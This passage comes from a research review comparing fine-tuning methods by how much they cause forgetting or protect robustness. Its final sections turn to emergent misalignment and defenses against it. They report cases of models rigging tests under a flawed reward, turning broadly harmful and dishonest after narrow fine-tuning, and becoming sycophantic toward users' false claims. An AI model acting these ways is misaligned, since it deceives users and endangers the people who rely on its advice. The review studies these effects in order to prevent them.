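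| Change in accuracy (points) | SFT, new task | SFT, other tasks | RL, new task | RL, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
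| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

Removing the explicit KL penalty from RL made little difference, except when the Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm, which omits GRPO's comparison between answers, learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot roughly as little.

The two papers agree that RL forgets less than SFT, that it usually ends closer to the starting model, and that on-policy data are the main reason. They disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across models, methods and tasks. For example, when a small Qwen model learned general knowledge, SFT on its own answers lowered scores on other tasks by 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0, while SFT on another model's answers lowered them by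 11.9 points at a divergence of 9.2. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of the mismatch could be noise.

SFT on the model's own answers is the hardest case for the KL account to explain. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model and trained on the correct ones. As in the example, this filtering kept the target close to the initial model, so forgetting should have been mild. But after learning general knowledge this way, a one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under RL. It also moved much further from the initial model, with a divergence of 39.3 compared with 4.1 under RL. It may have overfitted to the few fixed answers per prompt. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers from two Qwen models at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting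 and matched the accuracy of SFT on another model's answers.

Chen and colleagues explain RL's advantage with a simulation in which a model's output distribution has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT pulled probability away from the old peak to cover the new target, while RL moved the new peak and left the old one largely intact. With only one peak, RL forgot more than SFT. Even with two peaks, RL began to forget when the target was far from the model's existing outputs.

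### Bringing the benefit to supervised training

RL needs a reward, and many developers have only example answers. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses such examples for on-policy training, with one model acting as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question and generates an answer. The teacher receives the question and an example answer, and computes its own probabilities for each token in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

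Self-distillation depends on the teacher using the example well. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems without an example in the prompt and all of them with one. The prompted teacher was also fairly close to the base model, with a divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. When a single model learned three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones with self-distillation but not with SFT.

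Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT. It did worse than SFT in a 3-billion-parameter model, which was poor at learning from examples in a prompt. It beat SFT by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. It also worked poorly for teaching fundamentally different behavior, such as step-by-step reasoning in a model that had answered directly.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that self-distillation balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO on a programming task. A model trained with ordinary SFT on the same teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more.

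On-policy distillation can also use a separate teacher, and then the choice of teacher matters. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen base models on mathematics and tested them on seven general benchmarks. In some runs, the teacher was a copy of the same base model already trained on mathematics with SFT or RL. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Mathematics | General tests |
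|---|---|---|
| SFT | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| RL | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| On-policy distillation, SFT-trained teacher | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| On-policy distillation, RL-trained teacher | +14.2 | +0.8 |

Both teachers' students trained on their own outputs, but one forgot more than the SFT model did. On-policy data are not enough to prevent forgetting when the teacher has drifted.

Xu and colleagues also found that measuring drift only on the new task can be misleading about forgetting. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned from a larger base model changed its predictions very little on mathematics but lost 2.7 points on the general tests. When the same model was trained with RL, its predictions on mathematics changed nearly seven times as much, but it lost nothing on the general tests. Across methods, forgetting followed changes in predictions on the general tests more consistently than changes on mathematics.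 Measuring drift on general tests is less convenient for developers because they have to choose the tests.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) challenge the on-policy explanation most directly in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They trained small students to match larger teachers' token probabilities, varying only whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers, the direction of the KL loss, and the learning rate. In the main experiments, scores on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of who wrote the answers. With forward KL, the students learned the new tasks about equally well at both rates.

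This fits the earlier evidence that high learning rates cause much of the forgetting in full fine-tuning. But the learning rate probably doesn't account for the original result, since *RL's Razor* compared SFT runs at five learning rates, including the lower of these two. In Chen and colleagues' tests, SFT at a low rate never became as accurate as SFT at a high rate. Distillation may cause less forgetting because the teacher supplies probabilities for every possible token, while ordinary SFT supplies a single answer.

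### Accuracy on unfamiliar versions of the task

A model can keep its old abilities and still generalize poorly on the new task. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, tested this by joining language models to models pretrained on DNA, RNA or proteins. They tested out-of-distribution generalization on molecular networks, a disease and species absent from training.

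During SFT on the DNA task, the smaller model's accuracy on familiar networks rose from 68% to about 90%. Its accuracy on unfamiliar networks peaked at around 73% after two to four passes through the data, then fell to about 68%. RL after SFT raised accuracy on unfamiliar networks by about 5 points, mostly in the first few passes.

Using SFT for the first one to three of eight passes and RL for the rest generally gave the best OOD accuracy, around 78% on DNA. SFT alone gave about 71%, and RL alone also did worse than the mixture. An RL pass takes more computation than an SFT pass, so the comparison somewhat favors RL.

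On-policy distillation has shown similar benefits. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on articles about recent disasters, and it answered 98% of indirect questions about the disasters correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80% after SFT. Piskorz and colleagues found that students trained on-policy did better on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, though the advantage did not reliably persist after later RL.

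### When the reward is wrong

RL's bias toward solutions near the base model holds even when the reward accepts wrong answers. Suppose the question in the earlier example is a programming task, the reward is for passing a set of tests, and B is an answer that rigs the tests. The closest policy that earns full reward now cheats 25% of the time, up from 10% in the base model, and its divergence from the base model is still 0.92 nats. If the base model had cheated 30% of the time and solved the task honestly 10% of the time, the closest policy would cheat 75% of the time, with the same divergence.

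The theorem also covers only the prompts used in training. RL changes weights that the model uses for everything, so rewarding it for rigging tests could make it behave worse in other situations. Xu and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone can change a model's predictions more on general tests than on mathematics. None of these experiments used a deliberately flawed reward, so they don't show how far bad behavior learned from one would spread.

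Even a correct reward can fail to determine which goal a policy learns, as happened in CoinRun. If a policy that pursues the coin and one that just goes right act identically on the training levels, they have the same divergence from the starting policy there. Fesser and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their results. They scored only final answers, so they can't rule out that some of their models reached correct answers through shortcuts.

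## How far do the results hold beyond image-text models and natural photographs?

Most of the evidence that robust fine-tuning protects accuracy on unfamiliar data comes from CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs. Those experiments share three favorable conditions:

1. The pretrained model already does the task well. Zero-shot CLIP classifies most of the sketches correctly.
2. The shift changes how inputs look, but not what the labels mean. A sketch of a lemon is still a lemon.
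3. The pretraining data cover the shifted inputs. Captioned images on the web include drawings and paintings as well as photographs.

In its original form, weight averaging needs a pretrained model that makes useful zero-shot predictions, while linear probing needs features that already suit the task.

### When the pretrained model can't do the task

*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) compared methods on ImageNet, wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and microscope images of tissue in which the model had to detect tumors. The shifted wildlife photographs came from other cameras, and the shifted tissue images came from another hospital. Most of the training sets had only 1,000 to 30,000 images.

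The table gives average accuracy on shifted data over the small training sets. DINO is a model pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels.

| Accuracy on shifted data (%) | ImageNet | Wildlife | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 57.4 | 16.8 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, frozen with a new classifier | 27.5 | 19.1 | 77.3 |
| DINO, frozen with a new classifier | 22.0 | 19.8 | 84.3 |

A developer with few labelled ImageNet images would do better not to train at all, but on tissue images, zero-shot CLIP barely exceeds the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. DINO beat CLIP by 7 points on tissue images, although DINO's pretraining set was hundreds of times smaller.

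Singh and colleagues then tested LP-FT, WiSE-FT and model soups. They counted a method as a success only if it raised both effective robustness and plain accuracy on shifted data, compared with a reference model that had also learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs. Only WiSE-FT with CLIP succeeded on both wildlife and tissue images at every training-set size. With all the wildlife training data, it scored 4.8 points above the reference model on shifted images, while LP-FT with CLIP scored 6.1 points below it. The reference model has no zero-shot classifier to average, so Singh and colleagues averaged a linear probe with an LP-FT model, which lowered accuracy on shifted wildlife images by 5.9 points.

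The tissue result is not really a success for averaging, because the best weight for the zero-shot model was zero. Singh and colleagues set α to 1, which must mean the fine-tuned model alone, since zero-shot CLIP was guessing and scored 28.5 points below the reference model, while their WiSE-FT model scored 14.2 points above it. The other methods were unreliable on tissue. LP-FT with CLIP improved accuracy when all the training data were available, but did worse than the reference model with 15,000 images.

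Models of molecules differ more from CLIP because they can't give zero-shot answers, so a developer has to add a new head to predict a new property. *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared eight fine-tuning methods on 12 datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic or how well it dissolves. The shifted test sets contained molecules with unfamiliar core structures or sizes.

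For models pretrained without labels, linear probing was consistently the worst method. With one such model, Mole-BERT, linear probing averaged an AUC of 69.0 (guessing gets 50 and a perfect model gets 100) on classifying molecules of unfamiliar sizes, compared with 71.8 for full fine-tuning. Its average error in predicting solubility was 2.07, compared with 1.42 for full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained features don't contain enough information about these properties, so freezing them preserves little useful information.

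With only 50 or 100 training molecules, averaging was among the best methods for classification, but L2-SP, a weight penalty, was generally better for predicting quantities. With all the training data, averaging raised Mole-BERT's solubility error on molecules of unfamiliar sizes from 1.42 to 1.81. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting a quantity requires finer detail than sorting molecules into categories.

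The lack of a pretrained head may also matter. Liu and colleagues averaged the rest of the network but kept the fine-tuned head, which then received features it had not been trained on. If this shrank every output by a fifth, the AUC would stay the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores, but the solubility estimates would all be wrong.

When pretraining had used labels for related chemical properties, other methods did best, including penalizing changes in features and training only selected layers. Training only selected layers averaged 76.3 on classifying molecules with unfamiliar core structures, compared with 74.0 for full fine-tuning. The ranking of methods was similar among models pretrained in the same way, even when their architectures differed. Liu and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider first how the model was pretrained when choosing a method.

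### Questions about images

*FRAMES-VQA* (Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025) studied PaliGemma, the image question-answering model that Tian and colleagues had used to compare SPD with averaging. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 444,000 questions, using LoRA for every method, and tested it on nine other datasets. Six were close to the training data, for example with edited images or rephrased questions. Three were less similar, including one that requires outside knowledge.

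| Accuracy (%) | Familiar questions | Six nearer datasets | Three further datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.4 | 45.7 | 20.1 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 86.3 | 75.1 | 37.8 |
| Linear probing | 78.2 | 67.4 | 30.2 |
| LP-FT | 86.0 | 73.4 | 31.2 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 71.4 | 63.3 | 33.9 |
| FTP | 81.8 | 72.3 | 42.0 |
| SPD | 87.4 | 75.9 | 38.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on all nine shifted datasets, so there was no lost accuracy for averaging to restore, and averaging lowered accuracy on all nine. A value of α closer to 1 might have done less harm, because the zero-shot model was so far behind. SPD and FTP, which limit weight changes layer by layer, did better than averaging. SPD improved slightly on ordinary LoRA overall, and FTP gained 4 points on the further datasets but lost more than that on familiar questions.

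Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did no damage because it kept the objective and output layer from pretraining, as FLYP does for CLIP. Another reason is probably that the zero-shot model started at 20% accuracy on the further datasets, so it had little accuracy to lose.

This benchmark also includes a rare test in which the shift changes the correct answer. In one dataset, the image editors removed an object that mattered to the question, such as one of three dogs when the question is how many there are. Ordinary LoRA scored 69.4% on these images, compared with 94.4% on another dataset in which the removed object was irrelevant. The two datasets have different questions, so the 25-point gap isn't a clean measure of how much changing the answer lowers accuracy. None of the robust methods beat 69.4%, so staying close to the pretrained model evidently didn't improve accuracy when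 the answer changed.

Another dataset, VQA-CP, changes how often each answer goes with each type of question. Ordinary LoRA scored 86.2% on it, almost exactly the same as on familiar questions. Because accuracy barely changed, the dataset can't show which methods cope best with this kind of shift.

### Robots that learn a new task

In robotics, averaging has worked even though the pretrained model couldn't do the new task. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They began with a policy pretrained on 117 simulated tasks and fine-tuned it separately on three new ones, such as putting a pot on a stove, with about 45 demonstrations of each.

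The longer the policy trained, the worse it did on 20 of its old tasks. Eventually it got worse even at the new task under the same conditions as in the demonstrations. It also failed much more often when Yadav and colleagues moved the objects, changed the background or added distracting items. Carefully tuning the learning rate and training length did not solve this.

Their remedy, called RETAIN, is the same weighted average as WiSE-FT. They also tested it on a real robot arm, which learned to wipe a whiteboard from about 50 demonstrations and to put plates in a drying rack from about 100. Other methods, including LoRA, replay and freezing the language part of the network, succeeded 70–80% of the time in the familiar setting but only 30–50% of the time, on average, in new ones. RETAIN raised success in new settings to over 60% with the plates and nearly 80% with the whiteboard. The averaged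 policies also did about as well as the pretrained policy on 44 other real-world tasks. RETAIN worked best when the fine-tuning had included replay.

Yadav and colleagues chose α using one changed scene and then tested the policy on two others, so the method still needs some data from outside the training conditions. In simulation, policies with α near 0 almost never succeeded, which confirms that the pretrained policy couldn't do the new tasks. But it already had an output layer for moving a robot and had been trained on many objects and scenes. This suggests that averaging doesn't need good zero-shot performance, provided the old weights contain skills the new task can use. Wortsman and colleagues' earlier gains on satellite and wildlife images, where zero-shot CLIP scored below 30%, also support this.

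The robot study also has some of the best evidence that pretraining coverage matters. Yadav and colleagues repeated the plates experiment with policies pretrained on 20,000 recordings of robot tasks, on about 76,000, and on those 76,000 plus a larger private collection. More pretraining made little difference in the familiar setting, but in new settings it increased the advantage of averaging plus replay over replay alone. This is only one task, and the policies with more data also trained for longer. But the simulated tasks fit the same pattern, since averaging helped less there and the policy was pretrained on only 5,300 demonstrations.

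### When more pretraining means a bigger loss

Broadly pretrained models may have more generalization for averaging to restore, but they also have more to lose in fine-tuning. In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) measured this loss with eight datasets that share ImageNet's categories, including sketches, cartoons, hard photographs and corrupted images. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset in turn and measured how much its accuracy changed on the other seven. Every model had already trained on ImageNet, so it already had a suitable classification head.

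The table gives the average change for three models of the same size and design. ImageNet-21K has about 14 million images and LAION-2B has about 2 billion.

| Change in accuracy on the other datasets (points) | Pretrained on ImageNet | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Average of four models | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |
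| Elastic weight consolidation | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |

(The four models were the pretrained one, the fully fine-tuned one and two fine-tuned with penalties.)

Before fine-tuning, the LAION model was the most accurate of the three, averaging 60.4% on the eight datasets. Full fine-tuning cut this to 22.3%, while the model pretrained only on ImageNet rose from 41.8% to 43.1%. All three of CLIP's favorable conditions roughly held here: the LAION model did the task well, it had the broadest pretraining data, and the labels kept their meaning. So these conditions are not enough to make the usual remedies work.

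Averaging restored more accuracy for models with more pretraining, as it did for the robots. WiSE-FT gained 2.3, 7.2 and 16.5 points over full fine-tuning on the three models. But choosing between the LAION model and its fine-tuned version by coin flip for each image would lose only about 19 points, so averaging their weights was no better. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, the averaged model had always been at least as good as a random choice between the two models.

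With linear probing, the LAION model still averaged 58.4%, about the same as the best result from the ImageNet-21K model. The larger pretraining set therefore hurt only when fine-tuning changed the model substantially. Probing also tended to do worse on the new dataset, so it preserved accuracy elsewhere partly by learning less from that dataset.

Hwang and colleagues ruled out some explanations for the collapse. The LAION model learned the new datasets more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model, so it didn't simply overfit sooner. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's own validation photographs caused a similar collapse, so the unusual style of the sketches and cartoons wasn't the cause. CLIP's training method can't be the whole cause either. Among the smaller CLIP models they fine-tuned, those pretrained on 12 million and 15 million images lost 7.1 and 2.6 points, while OpenAI's, pretrained on 400 million,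 lost 24.1.

When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned a LAION model on only a few photographs per ImageNet category, accuracy fell sharply on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Changing the learning rate or the length of training didn't prevent this. Accuracy fell less with larger samples, which may be why CLIP lost only 3 points on sketches after fine-tuning on all 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. No one has yet explained why models with the most pretraining are so sensitive to small datasets.

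### Text

There is less evidence on distribution shift for language models. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which linear probing beat full fine-tuning with ELMo but lost to it with BERT, so the better method depended on the pretrained features even among early language models.

Tomihari and Sato, who found that LP-FT did little to improve their review classifiers on shifted data, also tried linear probing before LoRA. Probing first raised LoRA's accuracy on familiar Amazon reviews from 86.1% to 88.2%, but lowered it by 3.3, 6.5 and 0.6 points on the three shifted datasets. The advice to train the head first therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other fine-tuning methods.

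Tomihari and Sato did not test weight averaging. *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2022) found that fine-tuned language models still produce text that scores well when their weights are averaged with the pretrained weights. That result doesn't show that averaging makes the models more accurate on unfamiliar text. Averaging has helped after RLHF and in mathematical reasoning, but those experiments mostly measured abilities the models had before the later training, or new problems of a familiar kind.

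### Same attention, different robustness

To find out which internal properties make a model robust, Huang and colleagues examined PaliGemma's attention, which determines how much each part of the image or question draws on the other parts. In their two best methods, either the image parts drew mostly on one another or the question words did. They suggest that this focus within the image and within the question may make a model more robust. But in their own results, linear probing produced more of both kinds of focus than ordinary LoRA did and was 7.6 points less accurate on shifted data.

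Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, tested a similar idea by training small image classifiers from random weights on 100 ImageNet categories while also training them to copy the attention of a pretrained teacher model. Their attention ended up 97 times closer to the teacher's than the attention of models fine-tuned from the teacher's weights.

The copies were nevertheless less robust at first. Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on shifted data divided by ordinary accuracy. In one pair of runs, this ratio was 0.49 for the fine-tuned model and 0.44 for the copy. But training had stopped early, once ordinary accuracy leveled off. When Ponnock trained that copy for its full schedule, its ratio rose to 0.49, while its attention hardly changed. Robustness developed later than accuracy, so a comparison between methods can depend on when each one stops training.

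He then changed the attention directly, with a penalty that discouraged different parts of an image from drawing on the same places. The strongest penalty moved this property by half the difference between the copies and the fine-tuned models. At matched accuracy, the average change in robustness was less than 1 point at every penalty strength, with no trend. With only three runs at each strength, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. He also tested only small models and changed the attention in only one direction.

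Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a model is robust because fine-tuning preserved some internal property. Attention stayed the same while robustness changed, and changing attention had no detectable effect on robustness.

### Where the gains held

A gain here means higher accuracy on shifted data than ordinary fine-tuning achieves. The wildlife and tissue images are an exception, because Singh and colleagues compared each method with their reference model.

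| Setting | Main difference from CLIP on ImageNet | Did the gain hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | Weak zero-shot answers | Averaging with CLIP: yes. LP-FT with CLIP: no, with all the training data |
| Tissue images | Zero-shot answers near chance | Averaging: not really tested, since α was 1. LP-FT with CLIP: only with some sizes of training set |
| Molecules, pretraining without labels | No zero-shot answers | Averaging: for classification with few examples. Linear probing: no |
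| Molecules, pretraining with labels | No zero-shot answers | Training selected layers: yes. Averaging: small and inconsistent |
| Questions about images | Weak zero-shot answers | SPD: slightly. Averaging, LP-FT and linear probing: no |
| Robot tasks | Pretrained policy can't do the new task | Averaging: yes, especially with replay and broad pretraining |
| ImageNet variants, LAION-2B model | Small fine-tuning sets | Linear probing and LoRA: yes, with small losses from the pretrained model. Averaging: yes, but with large losses. LP-FT: barely |
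| Product and film reviews | New head on a language model | LoRA: yes on two of three sets, slightly on the other. LP-FT: small and mixed |

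## Can these methods stop narrow training from changing behavior broadly?

Those gains are all in accuracy. A language model can keep its skills through fine-tuning but lose its good behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained models, including GPT-4o, on insecure code that users had not asked for. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, so the code alone can't explain it.

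*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which rank-one LoRA updates to only a few layers caused emergent misalignment in models as small as 500 million parameters.

This makes emergent misalignment a direct test of robust fine-tuning. The reference model is an aligned model instead of a base model, and fine-tuning damages its disposition instead of its skills. A successful method would let the model learn the narrow behavior without changing its answers to other questions. The narrow behavior in these experiments is usually harmful, but a developer could have a good reason to teach something similar, such as writing insecure code for security exercises.

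### Why the change spreads

One possible explanation is that any fine-tuning makes a model forget some of its alignment training. Kaczér and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to 0.1% of general questions before fine-tuning, 0.3% after control training on good legal advice, and 25.3% after training on bad legal advice. For code, the corresponding rates after training were 1.3% and 4.0%. Forgetting may therefore explain part of the effect for code, but almost none of it for legal advice.

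Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of this work, the general solution requires smaller changes to the weights and is more stable.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful advice is a + b on medical questions and a on all others. Both numbers start at 0, and training on bad medical advice raises their sum to 1. Every training question is medical, so a and b receive the same gradient and both end at 0.5. The model's tendency to give harmful advice on non-medical questions has therefore risen from 0 to 0.5. The narrow solution, a = 0 and b = 1, fits the training data equally well, but its distance from the starting point is 1, compared with 0.71 for the broad solution. A penalty on distance from the starting weights would therefore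 favor the broad solution.

A penalty on changes to answers about other subjects would keep a at 0. But if the developer removed that penalty and training kept pushing the sum up, a and b would again rise together. Similarly, Soligo and colleagues found that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment in real models, but the misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty.

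Several researchers instead attribute the spread to a change in the model's persona, or the character it presents. They have found internal directions associated with an "evil" persona, and can increase or reduce misalignment by adding or removing them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that this is a general change of character. They fine-tuned six models on one or more of four harmful datasets, making 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 ordinary user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the center of the training prompts in the model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the center drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the average rank correlation with distance was −0.73. When they instructed four of the original models to act evil, harmfulness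 had no consistent relationship with distance.

The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended. But Li and colleagues have other evidence that the effect depends on the training data. Presenting the same content as coding tasks instead of ordinary questions roughly halved misalignment on average. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the misalignment direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

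### Five kinds of defense

Kaczér and colleagues compared defenses that a company could build into a fine-tuning service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, both already aligned, on harmful code, legal advice, medical advice and security advice. Each dataset had 5,400 training examples, with harm that was meant to be hard to notice. They tested five kinds of defense:

- The KL penalty compares the new model's predictions with the original model's on the harmful training examples.
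- LDIFS penalizes changes in features on the same examples.
- Persona vectors add an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights have less need to move that way.
- Inoculation prompting applies the same idea in words, by telling the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant.
- Interleaving mixes in harmless requests with good answers, equal to 5% of the harmful data.

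They also tried choosing the interleaved examples. For each candidate, they compared the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, L_mis, with the loss of the aligned model, L_al:

s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, s is about 0.5, and if they are 1.05 and 1.0, it is about 0.05. A high score means that the aligned model predicts the answer much better than the misaligned models do. The misaligned models were trained on the other harmful datasets, so selection didn't require earlier access to the current one. The best version also left out refusals, because including them had made the trained model's answers less coherent.

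These are the results for the smaller model trained on legal advice.

| Share of answers (%) | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| No defense | 25.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| KL penalty | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| LDIFS | 26.8 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| Persona vectors | 1.0 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5 | 13.6 | 18.1 |
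| Interleaving, random | 2.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Interleaving, selected | 0.8 | 15.0 | 21.7 |

Selected interleaving came closest to the goal, nearly eliminating broad misalignment while leaving the narrow behavior almost intact. The KL penalty and persona vectors suppressed both the misalignment and the narrow behavior. Developers who only want to prevent harm might welcome that, but this result suggests these defenses could also interfere with useful narrow training.

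The best strength for the KL penalty depends on the data, which a company can't know in advance for each customer. On legal advice, a strength of 0.03 left broad misalignment at 18.4%, while 0.3 eliminated nearly all the narrow behavior too. On code, 0.03 worked well, reducing broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% while the narrow rate stayed at about 50%.

LDIFS gave nearly the same results at every penalty strength from 0.01 to 1. It also barely affected the narrow behavior, so the penalty was probably too weak to constrain training. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against feature penalties in general.

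An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent, so a defense could improve its score by making the model incoherent. This is a concern for random interleaving. When the harmless examples equaled 20% of the legal data, broad misalignment fell to 0.7%, but 33.4% of general answers were incoherent. With selected examples, the misalignment rate was the same, but only 12.6% of answers were incoherent.

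Selection helped less consistently in the larger model. With 5% interleaving, broad misalignment from legal advice fell from 40.8% to 3.2% with random examples and 4.0% with selected ones. For medical advice, it fell from 35.4% to 11.3% with random examples and 7.9% with selected ones. Increasing the interleaved share to 50% brought all four rates below 1.5%.

Almost all these scores come from single training runs. For the KL penalty on legal advice at the same setting, Kaczér and colleagues report 2.2% in their main results and 3.0% in their comparison of penalty strengths. Differences of about one percentage point therefore mean little, but the gap between 25% and 2% is much too large to dismiss.

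### The cost to harmless learning

To see whether the defenses obstruct ordinary learning, Kaczér and colleagues made an arithmetic task in which the operators change meaning. In one version, a plus sign means "multiply" and a multiplication sign means "add". Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on this version from 0% to 30%, but with the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0%. The penalty also prevented learning in two more elaborate versions, but none of the other defenses did.

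Yet the KL penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy rose from 0% to 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 44.6% with the penalty. Both tasks were new to the model, so novelty alone doesn't explain the difference. Each Faroese question comes with a passage containing the answer, so the original model may already have given that answer some probability. In the arithmetic task, the right answer contradicts what the model has learned about the operators, which makes it unlikely under the original model, and a KL penalty discourages such answers most.

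Persona vectors had the opposite strengths. They did no harm on the altered arithmetic and improved the Faroese score, but they failed in reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Without a defense, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66% to 91%, averaged over three runs. Persona vectors, at the strength used in the main experiments, reduced its accuracy to 38%. The model reached 88% with a KL penalty and 91% with 5% interleaving.

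### When mixing in good examples was not enough

Another comparison was less favorable to mixing. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tested seven defenses, each of which could use about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. They kept this set small because developers can't collect alignment examples for every situation a model will encounter.

Mixing in alignment examples didn't prevent broad misalignment, and giving them enough weight to do so made the model worse at the medical task. A KL penalty computed on those examples gave the best trade-off, ahead of more complicated methods such as removing the part of each weight update that conflicted with them.

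Differences in the coverage and quality of the examples probably explain part of the conflict with Kaczér and colleagues. The number of examples doesn't explain it, because their 5% share was about 270, close to the 300 used here. Their examples came from a dataset covering a wide range of requests, while the 300 came from paired answers in which the better answer was sometimes not very good in itself. A more varied safety dataset also worked better when the experimenters mixed it in.

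Who wrote the answers may also matter. The model being trained had not written the 300 examples, so mixing them in also taught it their style. A KL penalty avoids this, as it did with replayed data in the Verilog experiment. But authorship can't be the whole explanation, because Kaczér and colleagues got good results from answers written by other models. Having the original model write the answers didn't consistently reduce misalignment further, though it did make the larger model more coherent. With 5% interleaving on legal advice, 1.7% of the larger model's general answers were incoherent, compared with 7.6% for random examples with their original answers.

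The two KL penalties also applied to different inputs. Kaczér and colleagues computed theirs on the harmful examples, so it directly opposed the behavior that training was meant to teach. A penalty computed on separate alignment examples leaves the model freer to learn the narrow behavior. Neither comparison tested both versions.

Finally, the two groups defined misalignment differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, Kaczér and colleagues counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned, while the other group counted everything below 80. If mixing prevents the worst answers but leaves many mildly bad ones, it would appear to succeed by the first standard but fail by the second.

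### Learning to agree

The second group also produced an unwanted change using training data with no bad answers. They taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the model confirmed it.

The model improved at this task and at related arithmetic that it had not practiced. It also became more sycophantic, confirming users' false claims even on questions it answered correctly when asked directly. The sycophancy spread to other mathematics and, less strongly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice. As in CoinRun, two rules fitted the training data equally well, "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user".

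The experimenters then added examples in which the model corrected users who were wrong about capital cities. These didn't prevent sycophancy about greatest common divisors. Only corrections about greatest common divisors did. Results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of defenses is less certain here. Still, the finding suggests that alignment examples can protect much less than their general message implies.

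### Misalignment that depends on cues

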